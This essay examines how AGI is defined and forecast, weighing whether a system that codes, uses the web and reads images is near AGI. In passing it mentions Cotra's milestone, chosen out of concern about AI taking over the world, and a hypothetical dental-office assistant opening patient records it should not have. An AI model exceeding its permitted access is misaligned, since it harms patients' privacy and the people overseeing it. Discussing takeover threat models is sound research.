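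Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared progress towards AGI with driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. For a driver in Chicago, "the Bay Area" is a precise enough destination, because the route goes west whichever city the driver is going to. Near the coast, the driver has to choose between San Jose and Oakland, and asking whether the car has reached the Bay Area no longer helps much.

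The comparison illustrates two problems. The Bay Area has no exact boundary, so people can disagree about whether an outlying town belongs to it. Travellers who name the same destination may also want to go to different cities. The word "AGI" has both problems, but the second causes more trouble.

The lack of an exact border around AGI can't show that AGI is impossible or that it already exists, as the ancient paradox of the heap shows. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it would follow that no amount of sand is a heap. If we replace the grains with points on a 100-point scale of intelligence, the same reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that nothing could ever be AGI. If we start at 100 and remove one point at a time, it leads to the equally absurd conclusion that a calculator is AGI.

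One solution is to set a cutoff, as countries do with the voting age. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at 100 points, so a system that scores 99 isn't AGI even if no customer could tell the difference. This is arbitrary but harmless, as long as nobody assumes the last point marks a large gain in ability.

Setting a threshold for near-AGI doesn't resolve a disagreement between people who use different criteria. Someone who cares about breadth and someone who cares about learning could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about how close it is to AGI, so more testing wouldn't settle the question.

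A system could satisfy OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and still fail a test of learning, which would give its critics good reason to keep arguing. Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself shows that AGI hasn't arrived, because a true AGI would end it, but this doesn't follow if people use different definitions.

Some people use in-between labels, such as "proto-AGI" and "minimum viable AGI". These sound similar but differ on whether the system is already AGI. A prototype comes before the finished thing, so "proto-AGI" suggests that the system isn't AGI yet and that more work on the same design will get there. A minimum viable product is the simplest version of a product that customers can use, so a "minimum viable AGI" is already AGI, though only just.

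The three-ability system doesn't clearly qualify as either proto-AGI or minimally viable AGI. Its abilities can't show whether its design leads to AGI, and calling it minimally viable assumes a particular view of what AGI requires. The labels also add another boundary to settle, between narrow AI and proto-AGI. The term "Emerging AGI" from Morris and colleagues is more useful because it specifies a level of performance.

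### Replacing the word

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI and, in Planned Obsolescence, proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone instead. This means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, robots and factories they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz, make chips from it and eventually invent replacements for materials that ran out.

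A system that codes small projects, acts across the web and understands images is extremely far from being a self-sufficient AI population, since it couldn't change a blown fuse. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Many people who believe AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the milestone, because it makes clear a disagreement that is easy to miss when people talk only about "AGI".

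Cotra chose this milestone out of a professional interest in whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would also destroy themselves. A company deciding whether to replace its bookkeepers needs a different milestone. For people who care about how fast AI progresses, the milestone used by Lifland and colleagues, a superhuman AI researcher, is a good fit.

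Even with a concrete milestone, it can be unclear whether it has been reached. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the AI industry and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them. But people who disagreed about this would at least be arguing about the same thing.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AGI is not a milestone. In their view, no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy, because organisations take years to put new technology to use. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses and governments would learn little about what to do next.

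The consequences of the AGI clause in OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft came from the contract rather than the technology, so the clause is not a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their argument is weaker against milestones that Cotra and others have chosen because of their consequences. If a company could replace all its researchers with AI, its rivals and its government would have urgent decisions to make.

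Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned about how the word affects research. They argue that vague goals lead to claims that nobody can refute, because people can always dismiss a failed test as a test of the wrong thing. They also describe a "generality debt", which builds up when people rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. For example, a dental practice might buy a "near-AGI" assistant without deciding which patient records it may open, and set limits only after it has opened records it shouldn't have.

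They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better aim than AGI in some ways, but it is hardly more specific, and researchers would probably disagree about it just as much.

Using a different term for AGI doesn't by itself remove the need to define it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" too much like science fiction, and Huxiu reports that he expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. People will still need his description of it to tell whether his forecast was right.

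The best reason to keep the word "general", which some people want to drop, is that vague words often mark real differences. Noon and midnight are clearly different even though no exact minute separates day from night, and the difference between Deep Blue and current agents is just as clear. Many AI systems still do a single job, so people need a word for that difference, and "general" is a reasonable choice.

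This reply works better for "AGI" than for "near-AGI". A rough word can distinguish Deep Blue from an agent that can run errands because they are so different. But to say how near that agent is to AGI, people must first agree on where AGI begins and whether to measure the distance in points, months or missing abilities.

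## How past expectations shape the judgement

People often decide where AGI begins by naming a task they think only a general intelligence could do. They usually reason from human examples, because a person who is good at the task tends to be good at many other things. When a machine does the task, they can conclude either that the machine is generally intelligent or that the task never needed general intelligence. People have erred in both directions, calling machines general too early and dismissing meaningful results.

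### Chess

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program might one day beat everyone at chess, but that it would do more than play chess. Such programs, he wrote, "will be programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. One might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

The guess was reasonable given what people knew about strong players, who make plans, recognise types of position and learn from defeats. Deep Blue instead examined about 200 million positions a second, scored the ones its possible moves led to, and chose the move with the best prospects.

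After Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996, Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it couldn't explain what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But Davis also thought the match proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it, which Deep Blue could not do.

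Davis added that this point would stand even if a later program beat the best human, as Deep Blue did the next year. That makes the match poor evidence for his view, because Kasparov's win can't have supported it much if a loss would not have counted against it. Davis was right about what Deep Blue lacked, but people could already tell that from how it worked.

After Deep Blue's 1996 chess match, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Samuel Arbesman describes this as moving the goalposts. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter's later view that Deep Blue's skill revealed nothing about how people play.

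The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that some scientists hailed Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory as a landmark on the way to a machine with human intelligence. The logician Selmer Bringsjord replied that chess was too easy a test, and that computers would never equal their creators. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* describes an alarmist interpretation in which Deep Blue was a forerunner of HAL, the murderous computer that beats an astronaut at chess in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

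Deep Blue turned out to be a poor marker of progress toward AGI, since today's language models owe little to its method. The chatbots of 2023 reversed Hofstadter's expectation, as they readily discussed poetry but often made illegal moves when playing chess.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has made the human brain extremely good at both, without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it may feel difficult more because we are poorly adapted to it than because the task itself is hard.

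Even experts can misjudge which tasks will be hard for machines. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The researchers expected a machine to take 5.6 years to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee, but 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates.

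Mathematics has moved much faster than that. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. In another survey in late 2023, researchers still treated the laundry as a future achievement, more than a year after the date their colleagues had predicted.

The same bias affects how people judge the three-ability system. A client who can't program will probably be impressed by its code and baffled by its simple mistakes about photographs. Neither reaction is a good guide to how general the system is, because both depend on what the client finds hard.

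### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Anecdotes about this, such as Hofstadter's change of mind, are easy to find, but it is harder to show that advances in AI cause people to change their standards.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a closely related idea in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. They first sorted human traits into "shared" and "distinctive" ones. According to Stanford's business school, participants rated people as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, but the gap was small for shared traits, such as using logic or language, and large for distinctive ones, such as having a personality.

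In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half of them "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the others one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 traits was to being human. Those who read about AI rated distinctive traits, including personality, morality and relationships, as more essential than those who read about trees did.

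Participants were randomly assigned to the articles, so the difference is good evidence that reading about AI changed the ratings. But Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone could decide that morality is more essential to being human than logic and still think that a machine with excellent logic is intelligent.

The participants had also only read an article. Santoro and Monin, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, ask whether people who use AI routinely still feel threatened by its advances. If they don't, the effect may be weaker among the office workers who will judge a system like the one in the test case.

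The experiment can help explain why someone who hears about that system replies that real intelligence lies in tact or friendship, but it can't show that the reply is wrong. An assistant does need tact, whatever someone's reason for mentioning it.

### Changing the test for good reasons

Hofstadter dropped chess as a test after a machine did well at it. Someone moving the goalposts would do the same, so to tell whether he was doing that, we need to know if he had a good reason to think chess was a worse test than it had seemed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, makes this distinction easier to see.

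Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are general and 900 are narrow, so a system chosen at random has a 10% chance of being general. A general system has a 90% chance of passing some test, so 90 of them pass. If only 5% of the narrow systems would pass, that adds 45, and the chance that a system which passed is general is

90 / (90 + 45) = 67%

If 90% of the narrow systems would pass, they add 810 passes to the other 90. The chance is then 90 / 900, or 10%, the same as before the test.

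| Narrow systems that would pass | Chance of being general after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 1% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

Hofstadter had in effect assumed that almost no narrow program could play world-class chess. Deep Blue, a narrow program, came close in 1996 and succeeded in 1997. Hofstadter then had to revise that assumption, and he was right to expect less general intelligence from the next program that played chess well. Arbesman's charge that he moved the goalposts seems unfair on this point.

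A critic moves the goalposts by raising that number without such evidence, because they dislike the conclusion. Suppose someone used to say that no narrow program could build a florist's stock-control system from a vague request, and now says that any narrow program could. We can reasonably ask them to name one that does, or at least explain how one would. Citing Deep Blue doesn't answer this, because it showed only that chess has a shortcut.

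It also helps if the critic names a new test before seeing the results. A critic could still honestly discard five tests in a row if each turned out to have a shortcut, but by then they should be less confident that they can pick a good sixth.

A discarded test may still be useful, as the third column of the table shows. If half of all narrow systems would pass the test, passing it raises the chance that a system is general only from 10% to 17%, but failing it lowers that chance to 2%.

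### Declaring success too early

The opposite error is at least as old. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create. He had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, a task few people can do. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon had underestimated how well a narrow program could do at tasks that people find intellectually demanding.

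Self-driving cars produced a different kind of premature confidence. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Cars could already drive themselves impressively in demonstrations, but most of the difficulty lies in rare events, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, which a short demonstration almost never includes.

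A good demonstration proves little. A flawless drive across a city, for example, is evidence that a self-driving car can drive, but hardly any evidence about how often it would kill someone. American drivers cover very roughly 100 million miles for each death, so a self-driving car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe.

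Early announcements of AGI tend to rest on impressive test results or bold extrapolation. Zoellner relied on results such as an SAT score to claim that AGI arrived in 2022, although chatbots at the time couldn't book a train.

Musk said in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet on it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. His 2029 forecast still has three years left and looks much more plausible than it did then. Another of his forecasts, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, was too early.

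By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and judged only one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Because the site picks the most prominent predictions, its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general.

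Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

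These findings mostly concern different things. Todd's clearest examples are test scores. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. The Ledger's misses are mostly about AI replacing or outdoing people in the world at large. Todd also notes that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment and economic output by now. Commercial success is an exception, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected.

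People who judge AI by test scores may think forecasters expected too little progress, while those who judge it by its effect on jobs may think they expected too much.

### What researchers expected

Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks are useful because they were written down before anyone knew the result. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the 2016 survey with 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The dates below are those by which respondents as a group gave a milestone a 50% chance of being feasible.

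| Milestone | Year of survey | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a simple Python program, such as one that sorts a list | 2016 | 2024 | coding models did this by 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | chatbots could do this by about the end of 2022 |
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2023 | by 2028 | well within the range of agents in 2026 |
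| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | AI solved one in September 2026 |

The coding forecasts were a few years too late, and the last forecast was more than two decades too late. Todd reports that even in December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, much as Hofstadter had thought that winning at chess would take more than skill at chess.

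The coding forecasts suggest that critics who deny that coding small projects amounts to AGI are not moving the goalposts. In 2016, researchers expected simple coding 37 years before machines that could outperform people at every task. In 2023, they expected machines to build the payment website about two decades before that milestone. Before machines could code small projects, most researchers would therefore have said roughly what these critics say now.

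This defence has limits. "Every task" is a stricter standard than many definitions of AGI, and it includes physical work such as wiring a house, which accounts for part of the gap. The defence also works only for people who already held this view. Someone who said in 2016 that only a general intelligence could build a website from a loose request needs a better reason for changing their mind.

### How wording changes the date

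Forecasts for AGI itself depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues gave half of their 2023 respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become that likely. They gave the others a number of years and asked for the probability. Consistent respondents would give compatible answers to both versions. But the group given probabilities put the 50% date 17 years away, in about 2040, while the group given years put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

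In the same survey, the predicted date was 69 years later when the question was about jobs rather than tasks. Grace and colleagues couldn't determine why. One possibility is that respondents asked about jobs had to think about particular ones beforehand, including surgeon and truck driver, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining a surgeon's day in detail may make full automation seem more remote.

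Definitions vary too. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a higher standard of performance but excludes physical work. An AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

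| Survey | What machines must do | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
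| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks, better than top professionals | 2050 |

The last date is less comparable than it looks, because the institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that happening at 80%. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the even-odds date moves to the late 2050s.

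Strangely, a panel in 2026 gave a later date than researchers did in 2023 for a standard that leaves out physical work, despite three years of unexpectedly fast progress. The groups were different, and some panellists may doubt that their colleagues will ever agree. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

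Writing the criteria down in advance can help guard against both errors, but many people don't do it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich grades his own forecasts every year, so in 2027 he will have to decide what he meant. The announcements of September 2026 didn't define AGI either.

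Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a much more precise question about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. One system must meet four requirements:

- pass a text-only Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, part of a former chatbot contest
- answer Winograd schemas, which test whether the reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages
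- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Forecasters on Metaculus at one point expected weak AGI by October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on a betting site. *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, from gentic.news, reports a tally by Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, in which only the Atari game has yet to be passed. The tally counts GPT-3 as passing the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 as passing the SAT. Metaculus requires a single system to do both, but newer models should be able to.

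People again misjudged which requirement would be hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it would be the Turing test, because that is the only part in which someone tries to make the machine fail. But the only requirement left is a game that was notoriously difficult for AI in the late 2010s. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a current agent might meet this requirement if someone ran the test under the stated conditions.

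The single-system rule matters most in this question. Under the wording Andy Matuschak reproduces in his notes, the system must not be "cobbled together" from parts specialised for each task. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

Suppose a narrow system has a 50% chance of passing each test, a general one has a 90% chance, and the results are independent. A single pass raises the probability of generality from 10% to 17%, but four passes by the same system raise it to 54%. If developers can connect four specialised programs, the four passes are much weaker evidence of generality.

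The three-ability system could probably handle the SAT pages and the pronouns in Metaculus's weaker AGI question, but it is unclear whether it could handle the game. The Turing test is an odd requirement, because an assistant that honestly tells people it is an AI would fail. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises Metaculus's stricter question for requiring robotics while leaving out long projects and new scientific insights. It argues that a system could meet even that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The weaker question doesn't require robotics, but it also leaves out long projects.

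### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning for the bet to be fair. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

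Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggest should mean $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges have not ruled yet, so the statuses below are estimates.

| Task | Likely status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | probable for the plot, unclear for the humour |
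| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | probably met |
| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without obvious inventions | probably feasible, if reliable enough |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | partly met, in the small games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | probably feasible, if software checks each citation |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | doubtful, because "bug-free" is so strict |
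| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | no good evidence |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | no good evidence |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | arguable, because of the results in mathematics |
| Turn written proofs into a form that software can check | probably close |

*Hurtling through 2026* checks a separate list of predictions that offers indirect evidence about the creative tasks. It finds that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play and the quality of an admired human one, which is a lower standard than a Pulitzer Prize.

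Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight of the tasks in their bet would be strong evidence of generality. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because hardly any human could write a prizewinning novel and also transform a science. Suppose a general system had a 20% chance of winning the bet for Brundage and a narrow one had a 0.1% chance. Success would raise the probability of generality from 10% to 96%, but failure would lower it only to about 8%. A system that codes small projects, acts across the web and understands images would fail, but this would be only weak evidence that it isn't general.

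Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win the bet. Three of the tasks call for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so even if AI does the other seven, it must also do one of these. The Nobel task, a scientific discovery, looks the most likely, since AI has already solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The bet may depend on whether the judges count a mathematical proof as a scientific discovery, and on how much help the AI had.

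## Arguments over whether the three abilities are enough

An ability is necessary for general intelligence if nothing can be generally intelligent without it. A set of abilities is sufficient if anything that has all of them must be generally intelligent. Abilities that are neither necessary nor sufficient can still be evidence of general intelligence, just as a cough is evidence of a cold even though many people have one without the other. Someone who says "It can code, use the web and understand images, so it must be close to AGI" may mean that the abilities are sufficient or only that they are evidence, and an objection to one claim may not apply to the other.

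### People who lack the abilities

None of the three abilities is necessary for general intelligence. A blind accountant can't interpret a photograph, most adults can't program, and people before 1990 had no web to use, yet all of them are generally intelligent.

Someone might answer that these people could learn. Most adults could learn enough programming to write a simple script, and the accountant can get the contents of a chart from a description or a raised diagram. That would make the capacity to learn the real requirement, and the description of the three-ability system doesn't specify whether it has that capacity.

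Christiano's work-based standard, by contrast, covers every task a remote worker could do, including programming, booking travel and editing photographs, so a system that lacked any of the three abilities would fail it. Intelligent people who lack one of the abilities don't count against this standard, because no single person would meet it.

*AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argued that the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were AGI. One commenter replied that if a typical person can do some task on a computer and an AI can't, the AI is "unambiguously narrow". Applied to people, this rule would make a blind accountant narrow for being unable to pick out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs, which is absurd. The rule might still suit machines, but its defenders would have to explain why gaps make a machine narrow but not a person.

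### Systems with the abilities and little else

Suppose engineers join three narrow programs with a switch that sends each request to one of them. One writes code from a standard form, one carries out fixed procedures on websites, and one reads pictures. A florist then sends a photograph of a handwritten delivery note and asks the system to enter the quantities on the supplier's website. The system can't do this, because the program that reads the note can't use the website or pass the note to the program that can.

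Three abilities can combine in seven ways: each alone, in three different pairs, or all together. A switch that selects one ability at a time covers three of the seven. With ten abilities, it would cover ten of 1,023 combinations.

A harness that passed results between the programs would solve the florist's problem, and the bundle could then fairly count as one system. But if the florist next asked for a condolence letter to a customer's widow, none of the programs could write it. The three abilities are not enough, because a system could have all of them and still be narrow.

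One could object that this bundle doesn't really have the abilities, since it can't follow an ordinary written request. The objection is reasonable, and it shows why the abilities are good evidence. In the discussion of Zoellner's claim that AGI had arrived in 2022, one commenter doubted that anyone could stitch narrow systems into an AGI and thought training a single model on many tasks was more promising. Developers have mostly taken that approach. A real system that handles varied errands, small programs and photographs almost certainly relies on a model that can also write the letter.

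A harder case is a human assistant who has all three abilities but each night forgets everything from that day. Some people with brain damage come close to this. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, yet he scored above average on IQ tests.

A human assistant who cannot form lasting memories could still take on an unfamiliar problem in the morning and solve it by the evening, so few people would call him narrow. But he could never learn Finnish or get to know a client, and his employer would have to leave him a folder of notes. He would also fail definitions of AGI that require lasting memory, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

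In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models with people who have memory disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome. Duffy doesn't think these conditions stop anyone from being generally intelligent. The comparison supports the case for the three-ability system, because a model's training is a little like the years before the assistant's injury. But the assistant can build on what he learned earlier the same day, and the system's description doesn't guarantee that it can do the same.

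### The case for yes

The argument that the three-ability system is AGI, or close to it, needs three premises:

1. "General" is the opposite of "narrow", so a general system can have gaps.
2. The system does as well as an ordinary adult at many different tasks.
3. Its failures resemble human failures, or more engineering would remove them.

Different writers have defended parts of this argument for other systems. How much each premise matters depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is. If a system only has to avoid being narrow, the three-ability system qualifies regardless of its failures. But if AGI means something close to the whole range of an adult's abilities, whether the system qualifies depends almost entirely on what those failures are like.

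### Whether a general system can have gaps

Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, takes the word "general" in its ordinary sense. Earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each excelled at one task and did nothing else. Sloan dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 performed better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained for those tasks. He imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 back to the researchers who described GPT-3, and he has no doubt they would call it AGI.

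Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Predicting the next word of any text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that masters it can respond to an open-ended range of requests. Some people who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but in language models, he says, language and reasoning are not cleanly separated.

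If either of them is right, the three-ability system is AGI, but not mainly because of those three abilities. GPT-3 couldn't process images or open web pages. On this view, adding web use and image understanding makes a general system more useful, and the commenter who wanted to give ChatGPT web access was proposing to improve a system that was already AGI.

In *Do we already have AGI?* (early 2026), Todd accepts that generality is a matter of degree and that any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. He sets the cutoff at the level of skilled humans because he expects the consequences to change there. An AI with large gaps in its abilities remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce and might speed up economic growth enormously.

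Todd and Sloan largely agree about what announcing AGI now would do. Todd worries that people would ask why the world hasn't changed more and stop taking the idea seriously. Sloan wants them to ask that. He suspects that the industry benefits from a goal that keeps moving further away, because it can always ask for a little more money and electricity to get there. Their disagreement is about how the public ought to feel, so further tests of the models wouldn't resolve it.

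The most scholarly version of the argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment article in Nature by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. In the passages that Daily Nous quotes, they say that general intelligence has no sharp boundary but that people can recognise clear cases, such as a human being, who has it, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A reader could agree that the three-ability system has some general intelligence and still deny that it is AGI, a term that for many people also implies human-level performance in all areas.

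Gaps in ability don't disqualify a system, because people have gaps too. But a system can be too broad to count as narrow AI and still fall well short of an adult. This one would fall roughly there, at the third grade of generality on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

### Whether it performs like an ordinary adult

*AGI is Here* sets four criteria that its author would have given in 2018. An AGI should think, plan, achieve goals, and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. The author had been delegating more programming to the new models than to a junior engineer, and judged that they clearly met the first three criteria and arguably the fourth.

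Being able to "attempt" a task is a low bar, because a meaningful attempt doesn't require competence. Commenters also pointed out that the author was using the models mainly for programming, where they were strongest. One commenter had expected Claude Opus 4 to be broadly capable because it planned so well when it wrote code, but then saw it become confused on tasks only slightly outside programming.

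Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. They add that current models have already shown more than we ask of any individual person. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects in the comments at Daily Nous that we also know how people acquired these abilities. He says a glance is enough to identify an apple in a grocer's shop, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make things that only look like apples.

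This objection is convincing as a point about evidence. When a person passes a hard exam, we can safely assume that they can also add two numbers and do their laundry, because we know a lot about people who pass exams. In early 2023, ChatGPT could get a middling SAT score, but when one of the people replying to Zoellner asked it to explain how to add 237 and 465, it made errors every time. Another said the AI of the day had flashes of superhuman performance alongside "frequent abject failures". A machine therefore has to succeed at a much wider range of tasks before we can be as confident about its other abilities.

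Maudlin holds that no amount of good output could establish intelligence, since a large enough lookup table could produce the same output. But nobody could build that table, and each new kind of task a real system handles makes it less likely that the system is relying on a shortcut. His argument is a better reason to test the three-ability system on more tasks than to ignore its results.

A third commenter on Zoellner's post fairly objected that critics should put the same questions to a person with an IQ of 83 before concluding that ChatGPT was worse than such a person. These arguments too often compare ChatGPT with an imaginary adult who never gets anything wrong.

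Todd thinks beating a randomly chosen person isn't very interesting, because employers don't hire people at random, so he chooses a tougher comparison. But he also lists tasks that the models of early 2026 did worse than almost all humans, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom, moving around simple websites, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. An ordinary adult, even one who is no good at programming, can usually manage the first of these.

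### Whether the failures are human or fixable

Language models sometimes invent facts. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories too and often state them confidently. The philosopher Elisa Freschi responds at Daily Nous that the models' mistakes can be completely different from human ones. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which of their own answers are unreliable, while a language model's errors are unpredictable.

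"Unpredictable" is a little strong, since models err more often on obscure subjects, but the professor's advantage is real. Suppose an assistant gets one task in ten wrong, and the fifth of its work that it marks as doubtful contains 90% of the mistakes. An employer could find those mistakes by checking only the marked work. Without the marks, checking a random fifth would find about 20% of the mistakes. Two assistants that make the same number of mistakes could therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

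The reply about learning has a similar problem. Children learn words from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues say this doesn't matter, because a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a year. The two are equal at chess, but the faster learner would be the better choice to learn a different game by next month. This is the old disagreement over whether to judge intelligence by breadth or by learning, and the example works only for people who already define intelligence by finished skill.

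#### The engineers' share

Zoellner's post also drew the objection that AI methods that can solve general problems on their own are very different from those that the world's leading AI engineers must first spend months or years adapting.

Suppose a small firm has 40 kinds of task for its AI assistant. If an engineer needs a week to set it up for each one, setup takes 40 weeks, and most of the flexibility comes from the engineer, not the assistant. If one week of setup covers all 40, the setup is more like showing a new employee round the office.

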